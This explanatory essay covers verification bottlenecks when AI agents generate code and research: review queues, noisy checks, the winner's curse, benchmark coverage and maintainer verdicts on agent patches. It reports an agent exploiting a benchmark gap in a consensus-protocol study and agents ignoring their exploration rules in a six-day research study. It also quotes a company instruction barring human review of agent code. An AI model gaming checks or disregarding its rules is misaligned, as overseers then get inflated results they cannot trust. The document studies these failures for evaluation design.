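*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

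After the target was announced, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Both kinds were in the same queue, so this difference doesn't measure how much the queue grew. The trend over time is more informative about that. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. This threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

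Waiting times for the company as a whole recovered, but mainly because fewer changes went through careful human review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but that measure would miss many problems, such as code that is hard to maintain. The company brought latency back down by changing the check, and these data cannot show how much coverage it lost.

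Some companies go further and rule out human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others in the debate want people to stay involved at every step. The queue model supports the claim that human review limits output, but it doesn't show whether the review is worth the delay.

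Scientific work faces the same pressure. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes how OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts while mathematicians were still studying a long one it had released a month earlier. Software can confirm that a formal proof follows from its starting statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement captures the intended problem. OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of the results.

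A team that doesn't want to wait for a check can build on unchecked work. Celik and Al-Hashimi call the outstanding checks "verification debt". In their account, an unchecked idea does no harm while everyone treats it as provisional, and the debt begins when a later claim or decision relies on it. The risk grows with each step: if each of five steps has an independent 80% chance of being right, all five are right only about a third of the time. Working ahead therefore makes more sense when the wait is short and the result is likely to be right than when it requires a long chain of guesses. Celik and Al-Hashimi recommend fixed points where someone must either finish the outstanding checks or openly accept the risk.

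### How agents use the available time

A slow check delays an agent's work but adds little to the cost of its tokens. In the 20-hour session that Zimmer and colleagues describe, the agent spent most of its time waiting for training runs to finish. It used few tokens because it sent the output to files and looked at them only occasionally. A screenshot from one session shows an agent more than eight hours in, with six training runs in progress, using no tokens while it waits for a status check.

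But an agent may also stop long before its time runs out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, two agents each had six days to answer the research question of an unpublished paper. One planned to explore for 42 hours and test three methods. When the first method gave some basic positive results, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after 5 hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, often based on small experiments. It never changed direction again, although it had 110 hours left.

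These agents had enough rounds. They could get an AI review of a draft whenever they wanted one, and across fifteen rounds of revision their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. The researchers expect that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same central faults. The evidence comes from only two papers, although a repeat of one project with an OpenAI model showed many of the same problems. That agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

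The rounds formula therefore gives an upper limit on how often an agent can learn from a check. Whether an agent reaches that limit depends partly on how well it judges how long work will take. Zimmer and colleagues found that agents often rejected ideas because they would "take too long to implement", although writing the code typically took less than a minute. They told their agents to finish all the work that needed no human input before reporting back. The agents in the six-day study acknowledged their rules about exploration early on and later ignored them. One possible reason for the difference is that the optimiser project had a numerical score, so the agent could always see whether another experiment had helped. An agent trying to write a publishable paper had only a reviewer's repeated rejections, from which it could learn that the work needed improving but not which new direction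 would succeed.

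## How a noisy check turns luck into apparent progress

A numerical score helps an agent choose its next experiment only if changes in the score reflect changes in the work. Suppose the sycophancy team trains the same recipe twice with different random seeds. The first model keeps its correct answer in 66% of test conversations and the second in 71%. An agent that mistook the second run for a new recipe would record a five-point improvement, although the recipe had not changed. In a single comparison, luck is as likely to hide an improvement as to create a false one. But when a team makes many attempts and keeps the one with the best score, luck biases that score upward, and AI agents make it easy to produce many attempts.

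### Sources of noise

Noise can come from the choice of test questions and from the training seed, which affects the model's starting values and the order of its data. A model that picks its words partly at random may answer the same question well once and badly the next time. A human or model judge may mark the same answer differently on a second reading. If the team wants to evaluate an idea rather than one program, the implementation is another source of noise, because two agents given the same description will write different code, and one version may work better.

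To measure noise, the team can repeat the check on an unchanged attempt, but it has to vary the source of noise it wants to measure. Asking one trained model new questions does not show how much the training seed affects the result.

Repeated runs can also reveal unexpected noise. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, set their models to choose the most likely next word every time, which should make the answers repeatable. Yet between runs of the same instruction on 600 school maths problems, up to 9.8% of the answers changed between right and wrong, and accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. This was probably because the servers grouped requests differently, which slightly changes the arithmetic and can alter a long answer. On two tasks with short answers, at most 1.5% changed.

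A team can collect repeats as it works. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, describe a group of AI agents that reruns a program with a second seed whenever its first score is only slightly better than the current best. The system then uses these pairs of scores to estimate the noise. With *n* pairs, the standard deviation of a single score is

*σ* = √( sum of squared differences / 2*n* )

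The 2 is there because the difference between two runs contains the error of both. If the sycophancy team reruns three recipes and the pairs of scores differ by 5, 2 and 4 points, the estimate of *σ* is about 2.7 points. Three pairs give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10 points. Even with 20 pairs, the interval would be about 2.1 to 4 points.

### How many test questions a comparison needs

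When the team compares two recipes, it should give both the same questions, so that an easy or hard draw affects them equally. Let *v* be the variance, from one question to the next, of the difference between their scores. With *n* questions, the standard error of the measured difference (its typical distance from the true one) is

√(*v* / *n*)

For answers that are simply right or wrong, *v* = *q* − Δ², where *q* is the share of questions on which the recipes get different results and Δ is the true difference in accuracy. If a new recipe fixes 6% of the answers and breaks 4%, then *q* is 0.10, Δ is 0.02 and *v* is almost exactly 0.1. Hu and Tang found values of about 0.03 to 0.2 when models rewrote instructions. Over that range, the standard errors in percentage points are:

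| Questions | *v* = 0.03 | *v* = 0.1 | *v* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.2 |
| 64 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 256 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The new recipe in this example really is 2 points better, but in a test of 16 questions it comes out ahead only 42% of the time, ties 34% of the time and loses 24% of the time. The team needs about 1,000 questions to bring the standard error down to half the gain. Testing both recipes on the same questions still reduces the error a great deal. If each recipe had its own 16 questions and answered about half of them correctly, the standard error would be nearly 18 points instead of 8.

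An inconsistent judge raises *v* even when two recipes don't differ. If a judge gives the wrong verdict at random on 10% of answers, two recipes that produce identical answers will get different marks on 18% of the questions. With 16 questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is then almost 11 points. Taking the majority of three verdicts lowers the disagreement to about 5%, as long as the judge's errors are independent. A majority vote won't help if the judge always marks long answers too generously, because that is a fault in coverage.

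More questions don't reduce training noise either. If the seed alone gives each recipe's score a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two recipes trained once each has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, even with a million questions. With 256 questions, the two sources of noise together raise the standard error to about 3.5 points. The team would gain more by training each recipe several times than by writing more questions.

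### METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview

A shortage of suitable test items affects one of the best-known measurements in AI, METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons double every four months, it would take almost 11 months to go from the low end of that interval to the high end.

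The interval is wide because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge such a model. Short tasks that the model nearly always completes give little information about where its success rate falls to half. If only ten tasks were long enough to help, a model that can complete half of all tasks of that length would pass three or fewer, or seven or more, about a third of the time.

Running the model again on the same ten tasks wouldn't remove the luck involved in which tasks METR had. Adding long tasks is slow and expensive, since a skilled person has to complete each one to establish its length. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because models that attempt the same tasks share part of the error.

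### Rare failures and the rule of three

The usual standard error is no use when failures are so rare that none appears in the test. The measured variance is then zero, which would suggest complete certainty.

Suppose the sycophancy team is worried about a rare but dangerous case, in which the model agrees with a user's mistaken belief about a safe dose of a drug. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The team can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the upper limit on the rate is

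3 / *n*

This is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the team can say that the rate is below 1 in 100. To say it is below 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials if one of them fails. Comparing two recipes takes even more trials. If one fails once in 1,000 conversations and the other once in 2,000, the team needs about 24,000 trials of each for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

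The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what users do. If the team writes 3,000 rewordings of a few questions, it may have far fewer than 3,000 independent trials.

It also assumes that the team chose the recipe before seeing the results. A recipe with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 has a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If an agent submits 100 such recipes, about five will show no failures, even though they are no safer than the rest.

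### The winner's curse

The same thing happens with ordinary scores. In what is called the winner's curse, the highest of several noisy measurements is too high on average, because the winner is probably lucky as well as good.

Hu and Tang derive its size for a system that proposes several changes and keeps the best. In a simple version of their model, the true quality of the attempts follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, and the check adds independent error with standard deviation *e*. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²). Let *κ* be the expected best of the attempts in standard deviations (again 1.77 for 16 attempts and about 2.5 for 100). The winner's measured advantage over the average attempt is

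*κ* √(*s*² + *e*²)

Real differences make up only *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²) of the variance in the scores, and on average the same fraction of the winner's advantage is real. Its true advantage is therefore

*κ* *s*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

Suppose the sycophancy team makes 16 attempts whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the check adds noise with a standard deviation of 6. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3 points, so we would expect the top-scoring attempt to appear 11.2 points better than average. True differences account for only 4/40 of the variance in measured scores, so the expected true gain is 1.1 points.

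Noise of 6 points is realistic for a small test. Hu and Tang found that ranking new versions against one another has 44 to 60% of the error variance of comparing each with the current version, because error in the current version's score affects every comparison equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. With *v* at 0.1, the remaining noise is 5 to 6 points with 16 questions and about 1.5 points with 256.

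| Attempts | Noise, in points | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 6 | 15.9 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

An agent that produces 100 attempts instead of 16 adds half a point of true progress and nearly five points of apparent progress. Cutting the noise to 1.5 points adds 1.7 points of true progress, although the result looks much less impressive. The team would need more than 100,000 attempts to get the same true gain with the noisier check. When real differences are this small compared with the noise, faster generation adds little until the noise falls. Cutting the noise to a quarter takes 16 times as many questions, so a team with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it between attempts and repeated checks.

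The figures in the table are gains over the average attempt. They equal gains over the current recipe only if the average attempt is as good as that recipe, and new ideas are often worse. If the average attempt were 5 points worse, the winner of the first 16 would appear to beat the current recipe by 6 points but would really be 4 points below it. The winner's curse occurs even when all the attempts are identical. With noise of 6 points, an agent that submitted the same recipe 16 times could expect its best score to be almost 11 points too high.

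### Systems that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems that improve their own instructions. A small language model from the Qwen family received its current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The system scored each version on a selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction, a rule the researchers call greedy. It repeated this for 20 generations with the same selection questions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang estimated true accuracy with a held-out test of 600 questions, which played no part in choosing the winner.

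In exploratory runs, every new version was scored on the held-out test. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites were better than the current instruction, depending on the model and task. On average, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. With 16 questions in the selection set, 1 to 51% of the winner's measured advantage over the other versions was real.

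They then wrote down five hypotheses and tested them in new runs with fresh held-out questions. The main study had four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each acceptance rule and size of selection set.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Greedy selection with 256 questions produces a better instruction than with 16 | Held-out gains were 10.5 and 6.4 points larger for the two models on TREC. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points, well within the error. |
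| The final score is closer to held-out accuracy with 256 questions than with 16 | The gap shrank by about 15 points in three settings. It shrank by 10.5 on Banking77, just short of statistical significance. |
| Greedy selection with 16 questions makes the model worse on Banking77 | Not supported. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points, within the error, and four of eight runs lost accuracy. |
| With 16 questions, a threshold based on earlier pilot runs beats greedy selection | Not supported. It ended 2.1 points lower on average, and was significantly worse on GSM8K. |
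| With 16 questions, choosing on one half of them and confirming on the other beats greedy selection | Not supported. It ended 1.6 points lower on average, and was significantly worse for the larger model on TREC. |

The second result is the clearest. With 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on the held-out test, but with 256 it scored only 1 to 5 points higher. This gap can differ from the overstatement of the gain, because the starting instruction's score may also be too high or too low. Hu and Tang wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of 336 had finished, but they had already fixed the hypotheses. They also ran two of the combined tests differently from the plan, which did not affect any conclusion.

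The gap between apparent and real progress was clearest when the system started from a good instruction. In a follow-up with a newer model and 16 questions, the apparent gains, measured by selection scores, were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 questions, the apparent gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. These averages are exploratory because the researchers added half of the runs after seeing the results of the others.

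Whether less noise also leads to more real progress depends on how much extra searching the noisier check allows. Hu and Tang tested two existing tools for improving instructions, using tests of 16 and 256 questions. MIPROv2 chooses from a list of candidates, which was almost the same for both tests. Its real gain on TREC was 5.8 points with 16 questions and 11.4 with 256. GEPA keeps writing candidates until it has used up its allowance of evaluations, so a smaller test lets it try more of them. With the same allowance, it found 91 candidates with 16 questions and 9 with 256. Its real gains on TREC were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points, although its apparent gain with 16 questions was 45 points.

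GEPA's result is a fair objection to the claim that faster generation adds little while a check is noisy. Extra attempts can make up for noise when some candidates are much better than the starting point, as they were on TREC. A team whose recipe is already good is probably closer to the worked example, where real differences were only a third as large as the noise.

Measuring the gain on separate questions makes the reported figure more accurate and adds few evaluations. A full run of the greedy system with 16 questions takes 1,280 evaluations, and scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions adds 128. Across 151 runs with different acceptance rules, this extra scoring removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. A single run's estimate was still rough, because the average real gain was only 6.2 points.

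These experiments used small models and tasks with short, automatically marked answers, and Hu and Tang did not study agents that write code. Under their model, randomness in longer tasks would make the winner's curse worse, other things being equal, but they did not test this.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Hu and Tang's results suggest that responding to noise by demanding stronger evidence before accepting a change often fails if the evidence itself doesn't improve. Besides the two rules in the table, they tried a standard significance test. With 16 questions, it accepted three changes in 32 runs. It rejected the bad changes but also nearly all the good ones, and ended 7.4 and 12.3 points behind greedy selection for the two models on TREC.

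Stricter rules did help with single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, the threshold based on pilot runs improved the average decision by 0.77 points compared with greedy selection, mainly by accepting fewer changes. This advantage disappeared over whole runs, possibly because greedy selection becomes stricter by itself when the questions stay the same. Once a version wins by luck, later candidates have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their data fit the explanation, but they did not test it separately.

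A rule can also require another measurement. In AUTOSCIENTISTS, all the agents build on one shared program, called the champion, so a false improvement would distort every later comparison. Gao and colleagues therefore added a gate. A new program replaces the champion if it wins by more than 2*σ*. If it wins by less, the system runs it again with a second seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the champion.

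If the champion's score were exact, a change that makes no difference would pass the gate 26% of the time, compared with 50% if the system accepted any higher score. A change that makes the program worse by *σ* would pass less than 3% of the time instead of 16%. The gate is much better at stopping harmful changes than useless ones. Its estimate of *σ* is uncertain, because the system stops updating it after only five pairs, all from programs whose first score was slightly better than the champion's.

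Gao and colleagues used the system to improve the training of a small language model, starting from the code Karpathy released for his own experiments. Each run took five minutes. The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. Its *σ* was about 0.0007. In one search that started from an already improved program, the score fell from 0.9777 to 0.9730 in 93 experiments. The agents accepted seven improvements, one of which was only a new measurement of the starting program.

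Most of the gain is probably real, even though the accepted steps averaged only about one *σ* each, which looks suspiciously small. The total gain was nearly 7*σ*, while the luckiest of 93 runs of an unchanged program would beat its own average by about 2.5*σ*. Gao and colleagues removed several other parts of the system to test their importance but did not remove the gate, so its contribution is unknown.

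A gate for individual programs doesn't show whether one research system is better than another. Gao and colleagues report that their team of agents reached a score of about 0.978 (lower is better) in 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. But results also vary between whole searches. Three independent searches by the team ended at 0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795, and the last was worse than the 0.9790 that the single agent had reached after 50 experiments. The evidence that the team was nearly twice as fast is therefore weak. The difference was much clearer on a protein-prediction task, for which they ran both systems three times. The average correlation with measured values was 0.838 for the team and 0.809 for the single agent, with standard deviations of about 0.004 and 0.006.

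### Different programs for the same idea

A team that plans to use the winning program can treat differences between implementations as real differences in quality, but those differences are noise if the team wants to know whether the idea behind the program is worth developing.

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured this on 31 tasks that involve classifying rows of data. They wrote fixed descriptions of ideas, such as stopping training early or filtering out uninformative columns, and had AI agents independently write programs for them, with 3,048 assignments in total. The main comparison covered 18 tasks. On each task, they scored five programs per idea on one part of the data, chose the idea with the best average, and kept its best program. They then used another part of the data to compare that program with the average of 12 new programs for the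 same idea. They did this with a tightly limited agent and with a freer one that could read and edit files over many steps.

| Average gain over the starting program, in accuracy points | Limited agent | Freer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen program, on the data used to choose it | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Chosen program, on other data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New programs for the same idea, on other data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

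The drop from the first row to the second includes the effects of the winner's curse, a change in the data and a slightly larger training set. The drop from the second row to the third is the difference between keeping the code and implementing the idea again. That drop was 0.38 points for the limited agent (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 points for the freer one (0.05 to 1.12). A researcher who took the first row as the value of the idea would overestimate that value at least fourfold.

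But the averages depend heavily on a few tasks. Without the most influential task, the difference between chosen and new programs falls to 0.20 points for the limited agent and 0.14 for the freer one. For the median task, the difference is only 0.03 and 0.02. When Ning and colleagues looked only at programs that a language model had judged faithful to the description, leaving out one task reduced the freer agent's difference from 0.33 points to 0.01.

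The study's four main tests measured whether the way researchers score ideas affects the quality of the ideas they choose. Two compared using one program's score with averaging the scores of five, and two compared the best score of three programs with the average of three. None showed a clear difference, though many tasks gave exact ties, so the tests could easily have missed a modest benefit. The study gives good reason to distrust one program's score as a measure of an idea, but it doesn't show that averaging several programs' scores leads to better choices.

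It also shows how a team can repeat the wrong part of a check. Accuracy varied between programs for the same idea, with a standard deviation of about one point, but between 69 and 83% of the programs had exactly the same accuracy with all three training seeds. A team that changed only the seed would therefore usually have seen no noise. Writing and reviewing a new program took 2.6 to 3.7 times as long as running another seed, but Ning and colleagues estimate that new programs were still the better use of time on these tasks. They estimate that a second seed would become worthwhile only if a new program took about 10 to 13 times as long as running another seed.

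## What a partial check leaves out

More questions, seeds and programs reduce noise, but the sycophancy team still won't learn anything about behavior its benchmark doesn't test, such as flattery in long conversations.

### Repeating a check to tell noise from poor coverage

A team can find out which fault it has by repeating the check many times and seeing whether the error shrinks. To do this, it needs some attempts whose true quality it knows from a fuller review. Let *b* be the part of the error that stays the same and *σ* the standard deviation of the part that varies. After *m* repetitions, the typical error of the average score is

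√( *b*² + *σ*² / *m* )

Suppose two checks each miss the true value by about 16 points in a single run. The first has only noise, with a *σ* of 16 points. The second has a fixed error of 15 points and noise with a *σ* of 6 points.

| Repetitions | Typical error, noisy check | Typical error, partial check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 15.3 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 15.1 |
| 64 | 2.0 | 15.0 |

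Without the fuller review, the partial check would look like the better of the two because its scores vary less. The repetitions have to vary whatever causes the noise, or the noise will look like a fixed error.

If a benchmark overrates every recipe by the same amount, say 15 points, it still ranks them correctly. The ranking can be wrong if the benchmark overrates some recipes more than others.

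### Estimating coverage

To estimate coverage, the team first lists what a competent user of the result would require, then marks what the check responds to. For a sycophancy benchmark made of short factual questions, the list might look like this:

| Requirement | Does the benchmark respond to it? |
|---|---|
| The model keeps a correct answer when the user states a mistaken belief | Yes, in short exchanges |
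| It does the same late in a long conversation | No |
| It changes its answer when the user is right | No |
| It gives an honest opinion of the user's own work | No |
| It stays as capable at other tasks | No |
| The recipe works on the production model as well as the small one | No |

The team should test the second column as well as fill it in. It could train a model to contradict everybody and see whether the score falls. If the score rises, the team has found a gap that an agent could find too.

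The software company Cognition builds this kind of test into FrontierCode, its benchmark of coding tasks. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the task's writer plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. The writer then creates a valid solution that looks nothing like the reference, to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real code changes can be too strict in this way, because programmers wrote them to validate one particular change.

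A team can also try a check on a large collection of good and bad outputs. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for test suites written by AI agents, using 619 programming tasks and 82,579 candidate patches (proposed changes to the code). The usual standard for such a suite is that it fails on the faulty program and passes with the reference fix applied. The best system met that standard on 59% of tasks, but its suites also accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones on only 9% of all tasks.

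The number of rows marked "yes" isn't a useful measure because the benchmark can safely omit a requirement that every recipe meets, while a single missing requirement might be serious enough to stop a release. The last step is therefore to compare the check's verdicts with a fuller review on a sample. Suppose reviewers examine 20 recipes that passed the benchmark and approve 12. The approval rate among passing recipes is then 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36 to 81%. Reviewing a sample of recipes that failed would show how often the benchmark rejects good ones. This comparison isn't possible if competent people can't agree on the list of requirements, as happens with some conceptual work.

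### Choosing the best attempt with a partial check

Suppose the team makes *N* attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. Measure both the score and the true value in standard deviations from their averages, and let *r* be the correlation between them. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, an attempt with a score of *z* has an expected true value of *rz*. The expected gain from choosing the top scorer is therefore

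*r* × *κ*

where *κ* is again the expected best of *N* draws. The winner's curse formula is a special case in which noise is the only thing that keeps *r* below 1. Here *r* also depends on coverage.

| Attempts | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 2.31 | 3.47 |

Sixteen attempts with the best of these checks give a gain of about 1.6 standard deviations, more than twice the gain from 100 attempts with the worst. A team with the worst check would need about ten million attempts to match that.

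In the running example, the agent and the $2 proxy check together cost $6 an attempt. At that price, 10,000 attempts cost $60,000 and, if the check has an *r* of 0.3, give an expected gain of 1.16. For a little over half the money, the team could put 16 attempts through a $2,000 check with an *r* of 0.9 and expect a gain of 1.59.

### When more searching makes the result worse

The formula assumes that *r* stays the same however hard the team searches. Suppose a check has an *r* of 0.9 for ordinary recipes, but one recipe in 1,000 exploits a gap in the check, perhaps by training the model to recognise the benchmark's style of question. This recipe scores 5 standard deviations above the average, although its true value is 2 standard deviations below.

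| Attempts | Chance of at least one exploit | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.2 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | −2.0 |

With these numbers, the team does best to stop after about 100 attempts. An agent that learns from its scores could reach the exploit sooner than random draws would, since every partial success moves it closer.

The team might not anticipate this. Across all recipes, including exploits, the correlation between score and true value is still about 0.88, so a fuller review of a random sample would probably find nothing wrong. Reviewers also need to check the top-scoring recipes, because the search concentrates exploits there.

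Partial measurement can also change how a worker divides effort. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this in 1991 for employees with several duties. For example, a teacher might choose between two equally tiring tasks, test preparation, which the school can measure, and encouraging curiosity, which it can't. If pay rises with test scores, only time spent on test preparation earns the teacher more, so the teacher shifts towards the tests. A fixed salary gives the teacher no such reason to neglect either duty. If people will do some work without a bonus, as Holmström and Milgrom assume, a fixed salary can be the best contract when the unmeasured duty is essential, even if the other duty is easy to measure.

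Training and selecting AI agents by score can have an effect similar to that of incentive pay. If an agent has limited time for each task, time spent on documentation that no test checks can't raise its score. A team with a partial check can do the equivalent of weakening incentives, the economists' remedy, by searching less hard. In the table, for example, 100 attempts are better than 1,000.

### A faster protocol that exploited its benchmark

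In a study of distributed computing, an AI agent exploited a gap of this kind. Servers that hold copies of the same data in different places need a consensus protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on the order of changes. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an AI agent designs such protocols, writes the code and measures the delay users would experience. After 20 rounds of search, the agent wrote a formal safety proof for the winning protocol. The whole process took about 24 hours and cost an estimated $199.

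The benchmark ran on an emulated network that added a separate random delay to every message. The agent's protocol exploited this by sending each request over two connections to the same server at once and using whichever copy arrived first. If a message is equally likely to arrive at any time from 20 milliseconds early to 20 milliseconds late, the first of two copies arrives almost 7 milliseconds early on average. On a real network, messages sent together to the same place rarely overtake one another, so the second copy would hardly help.

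The benefit would appear in every repetition of the benchmark, so averaging could not remove it. A held-out test did not remove it either. Burgelin and colleagues had told the agent that a separate test set existed and kept its details hidden, which discouraged the agent from writing code for particular test cases. But the same trick will also score well on a hidden test that shares the benchmark's assumptions. Held-out tests worked for Hu and Tang because the problem there was that the winner had been chosen partly by luck.

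While reviewing the code, the researchers found the trick and removed it before the final evaluation. They also removed a flaw that the protocol had inherited from an earlier published design. The proof was also only a partial check, because a person still had to judge whether its formal model matched the program.

Most of the project survived the review. In the final comparison on smaller networks, the average delay was 12% lower than the best alternative's when half of the requests were writes, and 33% lower when 5% were. But with half writes, the 99th-percentile delay was 14% higher. The final comparison also used emulated networks, so it would not expose any other unrealistic assumption the reviewers had missed.

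### METR's two gradings of the same work

In a 2025 study, METR graded an agent's code both by tests and by hand, and measured how far the two verdicts differed. The study used 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted every issue without seeing the tests. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the original human solution online.

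The agent's code passed the original programmers' tests 38% (±19 points) of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged none fit to merge without changes. Each had at least three of the five kinds of fault on METR's list.

Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing faults, and two had other problems with code quality. One also had a fault in its core functionality that the tests had missed. Apart from the functionality fault, these problems were about as common in the four as in the 11 that had failed, so in this small sample METR could infer almost nothing about the rest of the work from a pass.

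METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission fit to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. 26 minutes is a third of the average time the maintainers took to do the whole job. METR describes these estimates as very rough, and they did not come from the original programmers.

Zero out of four is weaker evidence than it sounds. If half of all test-passing submissions were fit to merge, there would be about a 6% chance that all four were unfit. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and the agent had only basic tools. METR suspects that more specific instructions would have closed part of the gap.

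### Maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench patches

A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source projects that grades patches with tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

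METR also measured the noise in the reviews by mixing in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, but on average rated them 90% of the way to being fit to merge, so many of the rejections were probably close calls. To adjust for the noise, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The average acceptance rate was then 24 points below the pass rate on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 35 points below before the adjustment. Even allowing for noise, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

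The adjustment assumes that the maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. If they accepted a tenth of the bad ones, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the patches were good, not the 50% that METR's method gives. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted rates for AI too low. Neither problem seems large enough to remove the 24-point gap.

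Maintainers rejected some patches for style, but they rejected others because the patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests missed functional problems too. The tests seem to rarely reject valid patches. When the maintainers reviewed a small set of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one issue.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one try, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. It also isn't clear that the gap is growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. If developers were improving only what tests measure, we would expect a clearer trend. METR also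 found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

Figures from everyday use look much better for AI. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects had merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents. However, projects often merge code without careful review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites one finding that 61% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review, and another that only 36% of rejected ones showed a clear failure by the agent. Merge rates therefore err in both directions as a measure of the quality of agents' work.

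Even a reviewer's approval can fail to establish that a change achieves its main purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents wrote to make programs faster. When the researchers measured 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered a gain by the study's criterion, while nine gave no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of the 28 cases where a fix came with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked.

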